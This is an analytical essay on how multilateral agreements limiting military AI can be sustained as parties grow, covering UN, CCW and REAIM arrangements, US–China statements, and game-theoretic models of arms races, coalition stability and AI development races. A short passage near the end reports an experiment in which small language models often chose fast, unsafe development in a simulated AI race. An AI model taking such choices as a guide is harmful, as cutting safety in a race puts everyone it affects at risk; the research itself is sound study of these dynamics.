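# Sustaining multilateral agreements on military AI as the number of parties grows

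## Military AI agreements today and the basic problem of keeping them

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use. It includes autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as able to select targets and use force against them without a human intervening. It also includes software that recommends targets or helps commanders plan, and systems linked to the command of nuclear weapons. Much of it is less dramatic, and Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists intelligence analysis and routine "back office" work among the things AI can improve for a military.

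States have discussed limits on military AI for more than a decade, in forums ranging from two governments to almost all members of the United Nations. An agreement is any shared commitment between states, legally binding or not. A treaty is a legally binding agreement, and a state that has accepted an agreement's obligations is a party to it. The number of parties affects what they can promise one another and whether they keep those promises. Arms control scholars have long debated these effects for other weapons. For military AI, the question is still open for groups of any size, because no known agreement on it combines binding limits with verification, the means by which parties check that others comply.

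### What an agreement can limit

A limit on possession bars a state from having a system, or from having more than a set number. A limit on use lets the state keep its weapons but restricts when, where or against whom it may fire them. A requirement of human control means a person must make some part of the decision to fire, whatever the weapon or target. States can accept one of these without the others. For example, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left its parties free to stockpile them.

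How easily compliance can be checked depends on whether an agreement limits possession, use or human control. Inspectors can count missiles, and unlawful use often leaves wreckage, victims and witnesses. Human control leaves much less evidence. An officer who studies a proposed target for ten minutes and one who approves it in two seconds may order the same strike, and outsiders could tell the two apart only from the system's logs, if it keeps logs and they are allowed to read them. Existing agreements on military AI nevertheless deal almost entirely with use and human control, and none bans possession of any system.

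### The existing arrangements

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified it, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. AFP reported that they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026. In November they extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, so the CCW still has none specific to autonomous weapons.

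Middle powers, states with significant but not dominant military strength, created a second forum. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, South Korea and Singapore hosted the second in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in February 2026. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, report that about sixty countries endorsed each of the first two summit texts and 35 endorsed the third. The commitments are mostly common sense, such as using AI in ways that comply with the laws of war. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, reports that 85 countries attended the third summit, but neither of the two largest powers, China and the United States, endorsed its text. China last endorsed a summit text in 2023, and the United States last endorsed one in 2024.

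Support clearly fell, but the reason is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn blame strained relations between governments, especially between the United States and Europe. But the 2026 text also tried to put the earlier concepts into practice, according to Hiebert, and a more demanding text might have lost some endorsers even without these strains. Evidence from one summit is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

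In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which more than fifty states had endorsed by late 2024. These states pledged to review the legality of their AI systems, test them, and put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses. Each state does this itself and does not have to account to anyone else for the results.

UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but every member can vote on them, so the votes are the closest available record of where all governments stand. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted three resolutions on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In one, members called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". Belarus,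 Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. A year earlier only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

Few states have joined the United States in opposing the autonomous weapons resolution. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly, passed it in November 2025 with 156 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign's later notice, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, gives a higher figure, apparently for the committee's vote in autumn 2026.

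The resolution on nuclear weapons did worse. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that integrate AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2026 the 75 countries that have committed themselves to abolishing nuclear weapons, none of which has any, urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

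In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping similarly agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States and China resumed talks in 2026. Xi's visit to Washington that September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). But the American summary of the meeting included a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Lonergan.

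Then in November Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it requires less, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

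| Arrangement | States | Legal force | What it limits | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties | Binding treaty, but no rules yet on autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | None |
| REAIM summit texts | About 60 (2023); about 60 (2024); 35 of 85 participants (2026) | Not binding | Use; human responsibility | None |
| Political Declaration (2023) | More than 50 | Not binding | Use, through each state's own reviews and tests | None |
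| General Assembly on autonomous weapons (December 2025) | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Not binding | Nothing directly; urges work on an instrument | None |
| General Assembly on AI in the military domain (December 2025) | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Not binding | Nothing directly; sets up exchanges of views | None |
| General Assembly on AI in nuclear command (December 2025) | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Not binding | Human control | None |
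| US–China statement (November 2024) | 2 | Not binding | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| US–China understanding at Shenzhen (November 2026) | 2 | Political understanding | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | None announced |

Lonergan classes the September 2026 US–China measures as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. She declines to call them arms control because they lack enforcement and verification. Most entries in the table would also count as confidence-building measures, or as something weaker.

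### Why a promise of restraint is hard to keep

The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or to arm, for example by fielding drones that fire without a person's approval. Each cell below lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented, but the dilemma itself depends only on their order.

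| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by arming. A does better by arming in both cases, and B is in the same position. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't change these payoffs, so both arm and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get from mutual restraint.

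States cannot enforce an agreement with each other the way companies can enforce a contract in court. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, can veto enforcement measures. Making an agreement legally binding may make a breach more politically damaging, but it does not stop a state from leaving. The United Nations noted reports in 2025 that several countries intended to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which is binding. Because no higher authority can compel states to comply, an agreement among them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer keeping it to breaking it.

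An agreement can hold if the choice is repeated. Suppose A and B face the same choice every year, and each restrains itself as long as the other has done so but arms for good after a violation. The threat is credible because arming is the better reply to a rival that arms. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. A state that keeps the agreement receives 3 every year, worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A state that breaks it receives 4 in the first year and 2 every year after, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good whenever δ is ½ or more. A government that cares little about the future, perhaps because it expects a war soon, has a δ below ½ and cheats.

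The calculation assumes that the victim notices a violation within a year. If the violator has an advantage for k years before the victim notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ ½. The discount factor δ must then be at least 0.71 for a delay of two years and at least 0.87 for five. An agreement that both sides would keep if violations were detected quickly can therefore fail when detection is slow.

Some contests over military AI may not be prisoner's dilemmas. If a system is so accident-prone that fielding it against a restrained rival would bring a payoff of only 2.5 instead of 4, each state prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the parties in it mainly need reassurance. Control of nuclear launch may be such a case, since few governments would want to hand that decision to software even if a rival did. Perry World House's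 *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for cooperation than other areas of AI or of nuclear policy. But such an agreement may change little, because the parties would mostly have shown restraint without it.

The situation can also be worse than the dilemma, if a leader ranks an open race above mutual restraint. Repetition then does not help, because there is no joint gain to protect. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and a leader who believes this and expects to win might have that ranking. Nobody has measured these payoffs for military AI, so the model can show what an agreement would need but not which of the three situations a given pair of states is in.

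### What can change with more states

Four parts of the calculation can change as the number of states, n, grows beyond two. One is the value of membership, because when the group is large, a state may benefit from the others' restraint whether or not it joins. Another is the strictness of the terms, because states with different arsenals and enemies have to accept the same text, and under a consensus rule the most reluctant state sets its limits.

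Violations become harder to detect as parties join, because there are more militaries to watch and many of them are of little interest to any one party's intelligence service. The most visible change is in punishment. Between two parties, the victim punishes a violation by arming in return, and only the violator suffers. In a larger group, arming in return also threatens parties that have kept their word, and each party may prefer to leave the burden of responding to another.

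These problems do not all necessarily get worse as more parties join. Many parties can share the cost of inspectors, and a violator may fear angering fifty states more than angering one.

### Why other weapons treaties come in, and where AI differs

The arrangements in the table offer almost no record of compliance to study, because nobody can show whether a state has complied where no state has taken on a verifiable obligation. Evidence on how the number of parties affects an agreement has to come from formal models, experiments, and treaties on nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons. The treaty record includes recent failures with few parties and with many. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 parties, ended without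 an agreed document, as Perry World House recounts. Lessons from these treaties about bargaining and withdrawal should apply to military AI better than lessons about inspection, because bargaining depends mostly on the states involved, while inspection depends on the weapon.

AI is dual-use, meaning that the same product serves civilian and military purposes. Hiebert cites press reports that American forces relied on Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, in their 2026 operations in Iran, for tasks including intelligence assessments and strike planning. Banning possession of such a model would mean banning a commercial product. Chemical weapons negotiators had a milder version of this problem with industrial chemicals, because inspectors can weigh and trace them.

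Software is also hard to observe from outside. A drone can look the same whether a pilot or a program decides when it fires, and an update can change which one decides overnight. Outsiders therefore rely on indirect evidence. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose findings Hiebert summarises, studied thousands of procurement requests from the Chinese military. Such documents are useful evidence of what an army wants to buy, but they don't show what software its systems are running.

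Finally, AI changes faster than diplomacy does. The CCW's parties had talked for more than a decade before they agreed on a definition of the weapons in question. The Pentagon, by contrast, signed a replacement deal with OpenAI on the same day that it blacklisted Anthropic, according to Hiebert. Rapid change matters for self-enforcement because the payoffs can change after the parties sign. In the two-state example, if a new system raised the gain from a violation from 4 to 6, the discount factor needed to sustain restraint would rise from ½ to ¾, and some states that had been willing to comply would no longer be willing.

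## What each state gains from membership as more states join

The two-state arms race model extends directly to three states. In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare (2021) considers states A, B and C. Each sees the other two as potential enemies and must choose between restraint and arming. A state that chooses restraint loses 1 unit, perhaps through reduced security or trouble at home. The benefits of restraint, such as lower tension and a smaller risk of war, go to all three states, including any that arm.

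The benefit ratio, r, is the total benefit that one state's restraint gives the whole group, divided by what that state gives up. Zagare sets r at 2, so a state that gives up 1 unit creates 2 units of benefit, and each of the three states receives 2/3 of a unit. In general, if m of n states restrain themselves, every state receives rm/n. A state that arms keeps all of this, while a state that restrains itself ends up with rm/n − 1.

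| States that restrain themselves (m) | Payoff to each restrained state | Payoff to each arming state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A state does better by arming whatever the others do. If both of the others restrain themselves, it gets 4/3 by arming and 1 by restraint. If only one does, it gets 2/3 by arming and 1/3 by restraint, and if neither does, it gets 0 by arming and −1/3 by restraint. The difference is always 1/3, because a state gives up 1 by restraining itself and gets back only 2/3, its share of the benefit it creates. For a group of n states, the difference is 1 − r/n. Each state therefore does better by arming whenever r is below n, although all of them would prefer universal restraint to universal arming whenever r is above 1.

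Two of the three states can still gain without the third. If A announces that it will arm, B and C get 1/3 each by both restraining themselves, compared with 0 in a three-way race. They form a cooperative coalition, a group short of full membership whose members gain from joint restraint even if outsiders do not restrain themselves. Members gain when rm/n − 1 is greater than zero, or m > n/r. In Zagare's example r is 2 and n/r is 1.5, so at least two states must take part. If r were below 1.5, states could gain from restraint only if all three took part.

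But B and C also face a dilemma between themselves. If B leaves and arms, its payoff rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and C's falls to −1/3. Zagare concludes that a third state makes the problem many times harder, because every pair inside the group faces the same temptation as the whole group.

A third state helps by making a majority for restraint possible. The political scientist Russell Hardin, whose result Zagare reports, showed that with three or more states a majority almost always prefers universal restraint to any other outcome. If one of three states arms alone, the other two would vote to return to universal restraint, whereas a vote between two states would be a tie. This may partly explain why resolutions on autonomous weapons pass the General Assembly so easily. But the state that arms still gains from doing so, even if it loses the vote.

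### Whether a larger group makes restraint harder

Each state's gain from membership depends on how r changes as the group grows. If r stays at 2, each state receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own restraint as more states join, and the temptation to arm rises from 1/3 among three states to 0.8 among ten and 0.98 among a hundred. A cooperative coalition needs more than half of the states, which means two out of three but 51 out of a hundred. With only two states there would be no dilemma, because each would get back as much as it gave up through its own restraint.

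Suppose instead that each state's restraint is worth 2/3 to every state, however many there are. In a group of ten, r is then 20/3, and n/r is still 1.5. So two states can form a cooperative coalition in a group of any size, and the temptation to arm stays at 1/3.

Both cases probably occur in military AI. If a state keeps software out of its nuclear launch decisions, it lowers a danger to almost everyone, and the benefit to one country doesn't reduce the benefit to another. With autonomous drones on a border, Poland would gain from Russian restraint but Chile hardly would, so counting Chile in the group raises n without adding much to r. Samuel Huntington, whom Zagare cites, thought that every supposed arms race among three or more states had really been a set of two-state races. Zagare disagrees and points to the naval competition among Britain, the United States and Japan before 1922.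 If Huntington's description fits drones, a large agreement on them is mostly a set of bilateral bargains, and the total number of parties matters less than whether each state's main rival has joined.

Experiments also suggest that payoffs affect cooperation more than the number of players does. Zagare reviews several studies from the 1970s that found less cooperation among three players than between two, and still less as groups grew. But in a 1976 experiment, Bonacich and colleagues found no simple relation between group size and cooperation. Larger groups cooperated more often if the gain (the difference in payoffs between everyone cooperating and nobody cooperating) grew faster than the group did.

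*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports two later online experiments in which group size had opposite effects. In the first, each participant had ten cents to keep or to contribute to a group of either four or forty people, and every cent contributed returned half a cent to each member. People contributed more in the groups of forty. In Zagare's terms, r was 2 in the groups of four and 20 in the groups of forty, so n/r was 2 in both. In the second experiment, an n-person prisoner's dilemma, fewer people cooperated as the group grew. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods* (2011) also cites an experiment in which groups of 40 or 100 provided a shared benefit more efficiently than groups of 4 or 10.

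*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) uses what may be the experimental design closest to an arms agreement. The benefit rose quickly with the first contributions and then leveled off, and intermediate-size groups cooperated more than smaller or larger ones. Security could level off in the same way once the few states with advanced programs have joined. However, the participants were individuals who played once for small sums, while governments know their rivals and deal with them for decades. The experiments are decent evidence against a general rule that larger groups cooperate less, but weak evidence about what size would suit states.

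### How a small coalition can grow

A cooperative coalition can use its gains to bring in outsiders through side payments, which can be money, technology, security guarantees or other benefits for states that join or comply. Schofield (1975), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Olson's Game of Collective Action*, argued that any coalition beyond a certain size must rationally keep growing.

Suppose B and C have formed a coalition and receive 1/3 each, while A arms and receives 4/3. If A joins, each state receives 1. The total rises from 2 to 3, but A loses 1/3 and will refuse unless B and C make up the loss. They can do so because A's restraint raises their combined payoff by 4/3. In Zagare's example, they offer A a total of 5/3 by transferring 2/3 to it on top of the 1 it gets from joining. That leaves each founder with 2/3, twice what it had before.

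The same arithmetic applies to larger groups. A new member's restraint is worth rm/n to the m founders together, which exceeds 1 when m > n/r. The newcomer gives up 1 − r/n by joining, which is less than 1. So any coalition large enough to benefit its own members gains enough from the next state's restraint to compensate that state for joining. Zagare sees something similar in the Washington Naval Conference of 1921, where the United States and Britain agreed on a plan and then offered Japan concessions to accept it.

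The argument depends on transfers that states can make and enforce. Schofield assumes that utility is transferable, so A gains as much as B and C give up. Money comes close to meeting this assumption. A security guarantee may not, and advanced chips or software could help A to arm. A must also keep to the agreement. If it takes the 2/3 and arms anyway, it ends up with 2, and each founder with 0, the same as in an unrestrained race. Making the transfer in instalments would limit the founders' loss, but only if they could see whether A was arming.

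Every state would also rather join last, because the founders end up with 2/3 each while the last state to join gets 5/3. Schofield's theory does not predict how the members will divide the gains, which Zagare says depends on how the coalition formed. Nor does it explain why B and C initially restrained themselves when each could have done better by leaving. Zagare suggests that a severe shock, such as a common threat, might lead two states to cooperate for a time. Alternatively, one state might be so large that its share of the benefit exceeds what it loses by restraining itself, so it can act as a coalition on its own.

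### Fear of a rival's gains

The analysis so far assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Military rivals also care about which of them gains more, and realists, a school of international relations scholars, argue that this concern often prevents agreements that would benefit both sides. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that the concern impedes cooperation between two states but argued that it matters much less when there are more than two competitors.

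As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose that states A and B can make a deal worth 2 to A and 3 to B, and that A judges any deal by its own gain minus the average gain of all other states. If B is the only other state, A's score is −1 and it refuses. If there are also eight states of similar size that gain nothing from the deal, the average gain of the others is only 1/3, so A's score is about 1.67 and it accepts. When there are many states, one that turned down every deal in which its partner gained slightly more would fall behind the states that made such deals.

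Snidal's argument is less encouraging for arms restraint, because the benefits of restraint also reach states that arm. Suppose that a state in Zagare's game counts half of the other states' average gain as a loss to itself. Arming deprives each of the other states of r/n, so it gives the arming state an extra benefit of r/(2n). With r at 2, this extra temptation falls from 1/3 among three states to 0.1 among ten, as Snidal's argument suggests. But the temptation to arm apart from relative gains rises from 1/3 to 0.8, so the total rises from 2/3 to 0.9. A weaker fear of relative losses would make restraint easier only if the other incentives did not worsen at the same time.

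Joseph Grieco, a realist, objected in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it. Snidal answered with an additional proof that the effect of numbers did not depend on the assumptions Grieco had questioned. Robert Powell's model connected the fear of relative gains to war. In it, a state worries about a rival's gain when the rival could use it to attack successfully, and much less when fighting would be too costly. By that standard, military AI is a hard case however many states join, since its purpose is often to improve the odds in a fight. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws on Powell and R. Harrison Wagner to dismiss the whole debate. On this view, states bargain over how to divide things, so a larger share for one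 side always means a smaller share for the other.

Snidal allowed that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are much more central than the rest. If A in the ten-state example gives B nine tenths of the weight in its comparison, A's score falls to −0.7 and the deal fails again. An agreement on AI with 128 parties could therefore be nearly as vulnerable to rivalry between the United States and China as an agreement between those two alone.

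How far the United States and China dominate military AI depends on the system. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability, as a game between two states. They justify this simplification on the grounds that the computing infrastructure and talent needed to build superintelligence are extremely concentrated. The simplification may also be fair for military uses of the most advanced general-purpose models, but it is wrong for armed drones, which Ukraine, Russia, Turkey, Iran and Israel all build. An agreement on drones has to satisfy more rivals, many of which watch a neighbour more closely than they watch the United States or China.

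### Why some members are worth more than others

The condition m > n/r assumes that all states are equal, so it can be badly wrong for an agreement among unequal ones. Suppose that restraint by each of two leading developers is worth 0.6 to every state, and that restraint by each of a hundred other states is worth only 0.003. An agreement between the two leaders gives each of them a benefit of 1.2, which is more than the 1 that each gives up by exercising restraint. An agreement between one leader and all hundred other states has 101 parties but gives that leader only 0.9, so it would do better to arm.

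States without advanced programs also give up little by promising restraint. Zagare identifies two conditions that make multilateral arms control likely. One is a strong common interest, and the other is that states give up little by agreeing, as in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971. A long list of parties can therefore indicate that the terms required little of most of them.

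In some situations, the risk everyone faces depends only on the least careful state. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in the contest that follows, but if any player goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, even if they value victory differently. Only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last, so a promise from a state that was never going to be the most reckless has no effect. If AI in nuclear command works like this, recruiting the most careful nuclear-armed states would be easy but would achieve almost nothing.

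A state with no advanced military AI can still help sustain an agreement if it controls the supply of computing power that others need to build such systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading power and a follower six months behind it. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of any country. In that scenario, suppliers that kept the follower from matching the leader's computing power would delay its catching up by 7.6 months.

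The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on leading chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Dutch cooperation may therefore matter more than one would expect from the country's armed forces. Taiwan's cooperation is harder to secure because it is not a UN member.

Other states matter because they could host work that a party has promised not to do at home. The party might rent a data centre abroad to train a targeting system, or move its tests to a foreign range. Bringing likely hosts into the agreement closes that route. This gives a state with cheap electricity and large data centres some bargaining power, even if it has no developers of its own.

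The value of legitimacy is harder to show. Wide membership may make a violation more embarrassing and give domestic critics of a weapon something to cite. However, the United States shifted to opposing the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025, even though other governments overwhelmingly supported it. Legitimacy may matter more to middle powers that want to be seen as responsible than to the two countries whose restraint would add the most security.

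### Races with more than two competitors

Researchers have used formal models of AI races to study the related question of whether each competitor becomes more or less careful as others enter. Most of these models are about companies, and the danger is usually that developers lose control of very advanced AI. The models apply to armed forces best where one side's haste endangers everybody, as it could in nuclear command. They apply less well to ordinary battlefield systems, whose failures mostly hurt the people nearby.

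Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the early model that later work starts from. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a race among n developers, each of which has a certain capability and chooses how much safety to add, which slows it down. The developer that is fastest after this slowdown wins, and if it has skimped on safety, disaster may follow. Each developer therefore has a reason to cut safety, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding developers can increase the danger.

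Recent models disagree about what each state gains from membership as more states join. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the model of the two powers, calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a racing laboratory will accept it. The required reduction is 5.0% a month with two laboratories, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the resulting probabilities of catastrophe are 53%, 75% and 81%. These figures rise with the number of laboratories because each one is responsible for a smaller part of the total risk, so its own caution achieves less, and because it can take the prize from more rivals by arriving early.

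The levels come from assumptions, since Gan takes the 75% from a published scenario and fits the model so that three laboratories race at a chosen speed. The direction of change is more informative, though it depends partly on how risk grows with the number of laboratories. The figures above assume that at a given speed the industry's total risk is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of risk, each may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one laboratory to five.

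Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect the outcome to be bad on balance. Dziuda explains, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

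Polborn's own 2025 model gives the opposite result. A single player is fairly careful, two players are the most reckless, and adding more reduces recklessness, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many players. A player that loosens its restrictions slightly improves its chance of winning in proportion to (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of players. That value is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. But Polborn states this result for cases where the prize is relatively small. Under his formula, three players are worse than two if the most reckless player would gain more from victory than it would lose from a catastrophe.

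Much of the disagreement is about how risks combine. In Gan's first calculation, the dangers from all laboratories add up, and each laboratory's share of the total shrinks as others enter. In Polborn's model, the least careful player sets the danger for everyone, so a player that is less careful than the rest causes all of the extra risk and takes all of it into account. Accidents with autonomous weapons probably add up across armies, while a war that starts because one nuclear-armed state trusted a faulty warning system is closer to Polborn's case. Adding participants could therefore have opposite effects on two parts of the same military AI agreement.

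Shared danger does not reliably stop a race, even between two competitors. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms race when the risk of a shared disaster is low, but that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead finds that the size of a catastrophe does not affect each competitor's choice, because it would harm the winner and the loser equally. The paper reports the same result for n players.

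Direct tests with more than two competitors are scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a game in which they chose between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development, and those who fell behind took more risks. A larger race leaves more participants behind the leader, so it might also produce more risk-taking. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the game with three, four and five players, but the players were language models. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano, another small OpenAI model, chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time.

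Neither model shows a steady trend. Pham and colleagues do not claim to have isolated an effect of group size, and they warn that changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. The results apply only to these two models in this game, and a defence ministry may behave very differently.

The race models also bear on whether one state's restraint encourages others to follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, according to UChicago Harris, expect rivals to slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model with n competitors, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize for winning is more than n(n − 2) times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses. Below that threshold, they speed up. With two competitors the threshold is zero, so any prize is enough, but the prize must be more than three times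 as large with three competitors and more than fifteen times with five. If military competition works in a similar way, a state that restrains itself first is more likely to persuade a single rival to follow than to persuade four, and in a larger group several of the leading states would need to commit together.

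## How many states join and how strict the terms can be

Members of a cooperative coalition are better off than they would be in an open race, but each might do better still by leaving while the others stay. Economists have studied this problem in environmental treaties since the early 1990s, because a country that stays out of a climate agreement still benefits from other countries' emission cuts. Their models are the most developed theory of how many states will join an agreement that nobody can enforce. They describe pollution, so they apply to weapons only by analogy.

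### When a coalition is stable

Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, set out the two conditions these models use. An agreement has internal stability if no member would gain by leaving, and external stability if no outsider would gain by joining. If both conditions hold, the membership stays the same.

In an example with ten states and the payoffs from Zagare's arms race model, when m states restrain themselves, each of them gets rm/10 − 1 and each arming state gets rm/10. In this example, the members also reconsider whenever one of them leaves, and they dissolve the agreement if they would lose by continuing. If the agreement dissolves, every state arms and gets 0.

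Suppose that r is 2.4, so that one state's restraint is worth 0.24 to every state. Five members get 0.24 × 5 − 1 = 0.20 each. If one leaves, the other four would get −0.04 each by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0 instead of the 0.20 it would get by staying. An outsider gets 1.20 while the five restrain themselves and would get only 0.44 as a sixth member, so it stays out. A coalition of six would shrink, because a member could go from 0.44 to 1.20 by leaving while the other five continued.

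If r doubles to 4.8, three states get 0.44 each by restraining themselves together, while two would get −0.04 each. By the same reasoning, the stable coalition has three members.

| | r = 2.4 | r = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable number of members | 5 | 3 |
| Payoff to each member | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Payoff to each outsider | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Payoff to each state if all ten take part | 1.40 | 3.80 |
| Share of the possible total gain achieved | 50% | 30% |

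The coalition shrinks as restraint becomes more valuable because a smaller group can then benefit from its own restraint. If a group would still benefit after losing a member, that member can leave without ending the agreement. The stable coalition is therefore the smallest group that benefits. If one state's restraint is worth 0.24 to every state, regardless of how many states there are, that group has five members whether there are ten states or a hundred.

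The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion about environmental treaties in 1994. In his model, a self-enforcing agreement can attract many countries when cooperation would add little, but it often stays small when cooperation would add a lot. Grabisch and colleagues report that, in Barrett's article and another from 1993, only two or three countries typically join unless they have an additional incentive. In later work, the maximum was four for a common class of cost and benefit functions, regardless of the number of countries.

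The example has a second stable outcome, in which no state restrains itself, because a state that did so alone would get −0.76. The example also doesn't determine which five states form the coalition. Each state would rather stay outside, since outsiders get six times as much as members, so all ten have a reason to wait for others to join first.

### What the result depends on

The size of the stable coalition depends heavily on what a state expects to happen after it leaves. If it expects the others to continue regardless, it always gains by leaving, so no coalition is stable. If it expects the whole agreement to collapse, it would lose 1.40 by leaving the full group of ten when r is 2.4, so universal membership is stable. Grabisch and colleagues explain that the agreements in a separate line of research include every country because that research assumes such a collapse.

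Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis proposed an intermediate assumption in 2006, in which a country works out what further departures its exit would cause. When r is 2.4, a state that left the full group of ten would set off departures until five members remained. It would then get 1.20, which is less than the 1.40 it had, so all ten stay. When r is 4.8, the same reasoning makes coalitions of three, six and nine stable. The pessimistic result therefore depends partly on assuming that states are short-sighted. But the larger coalitions would last only if governments predicted one another's reactions accurately, and the secrecy of military AI programs makes that difficult.

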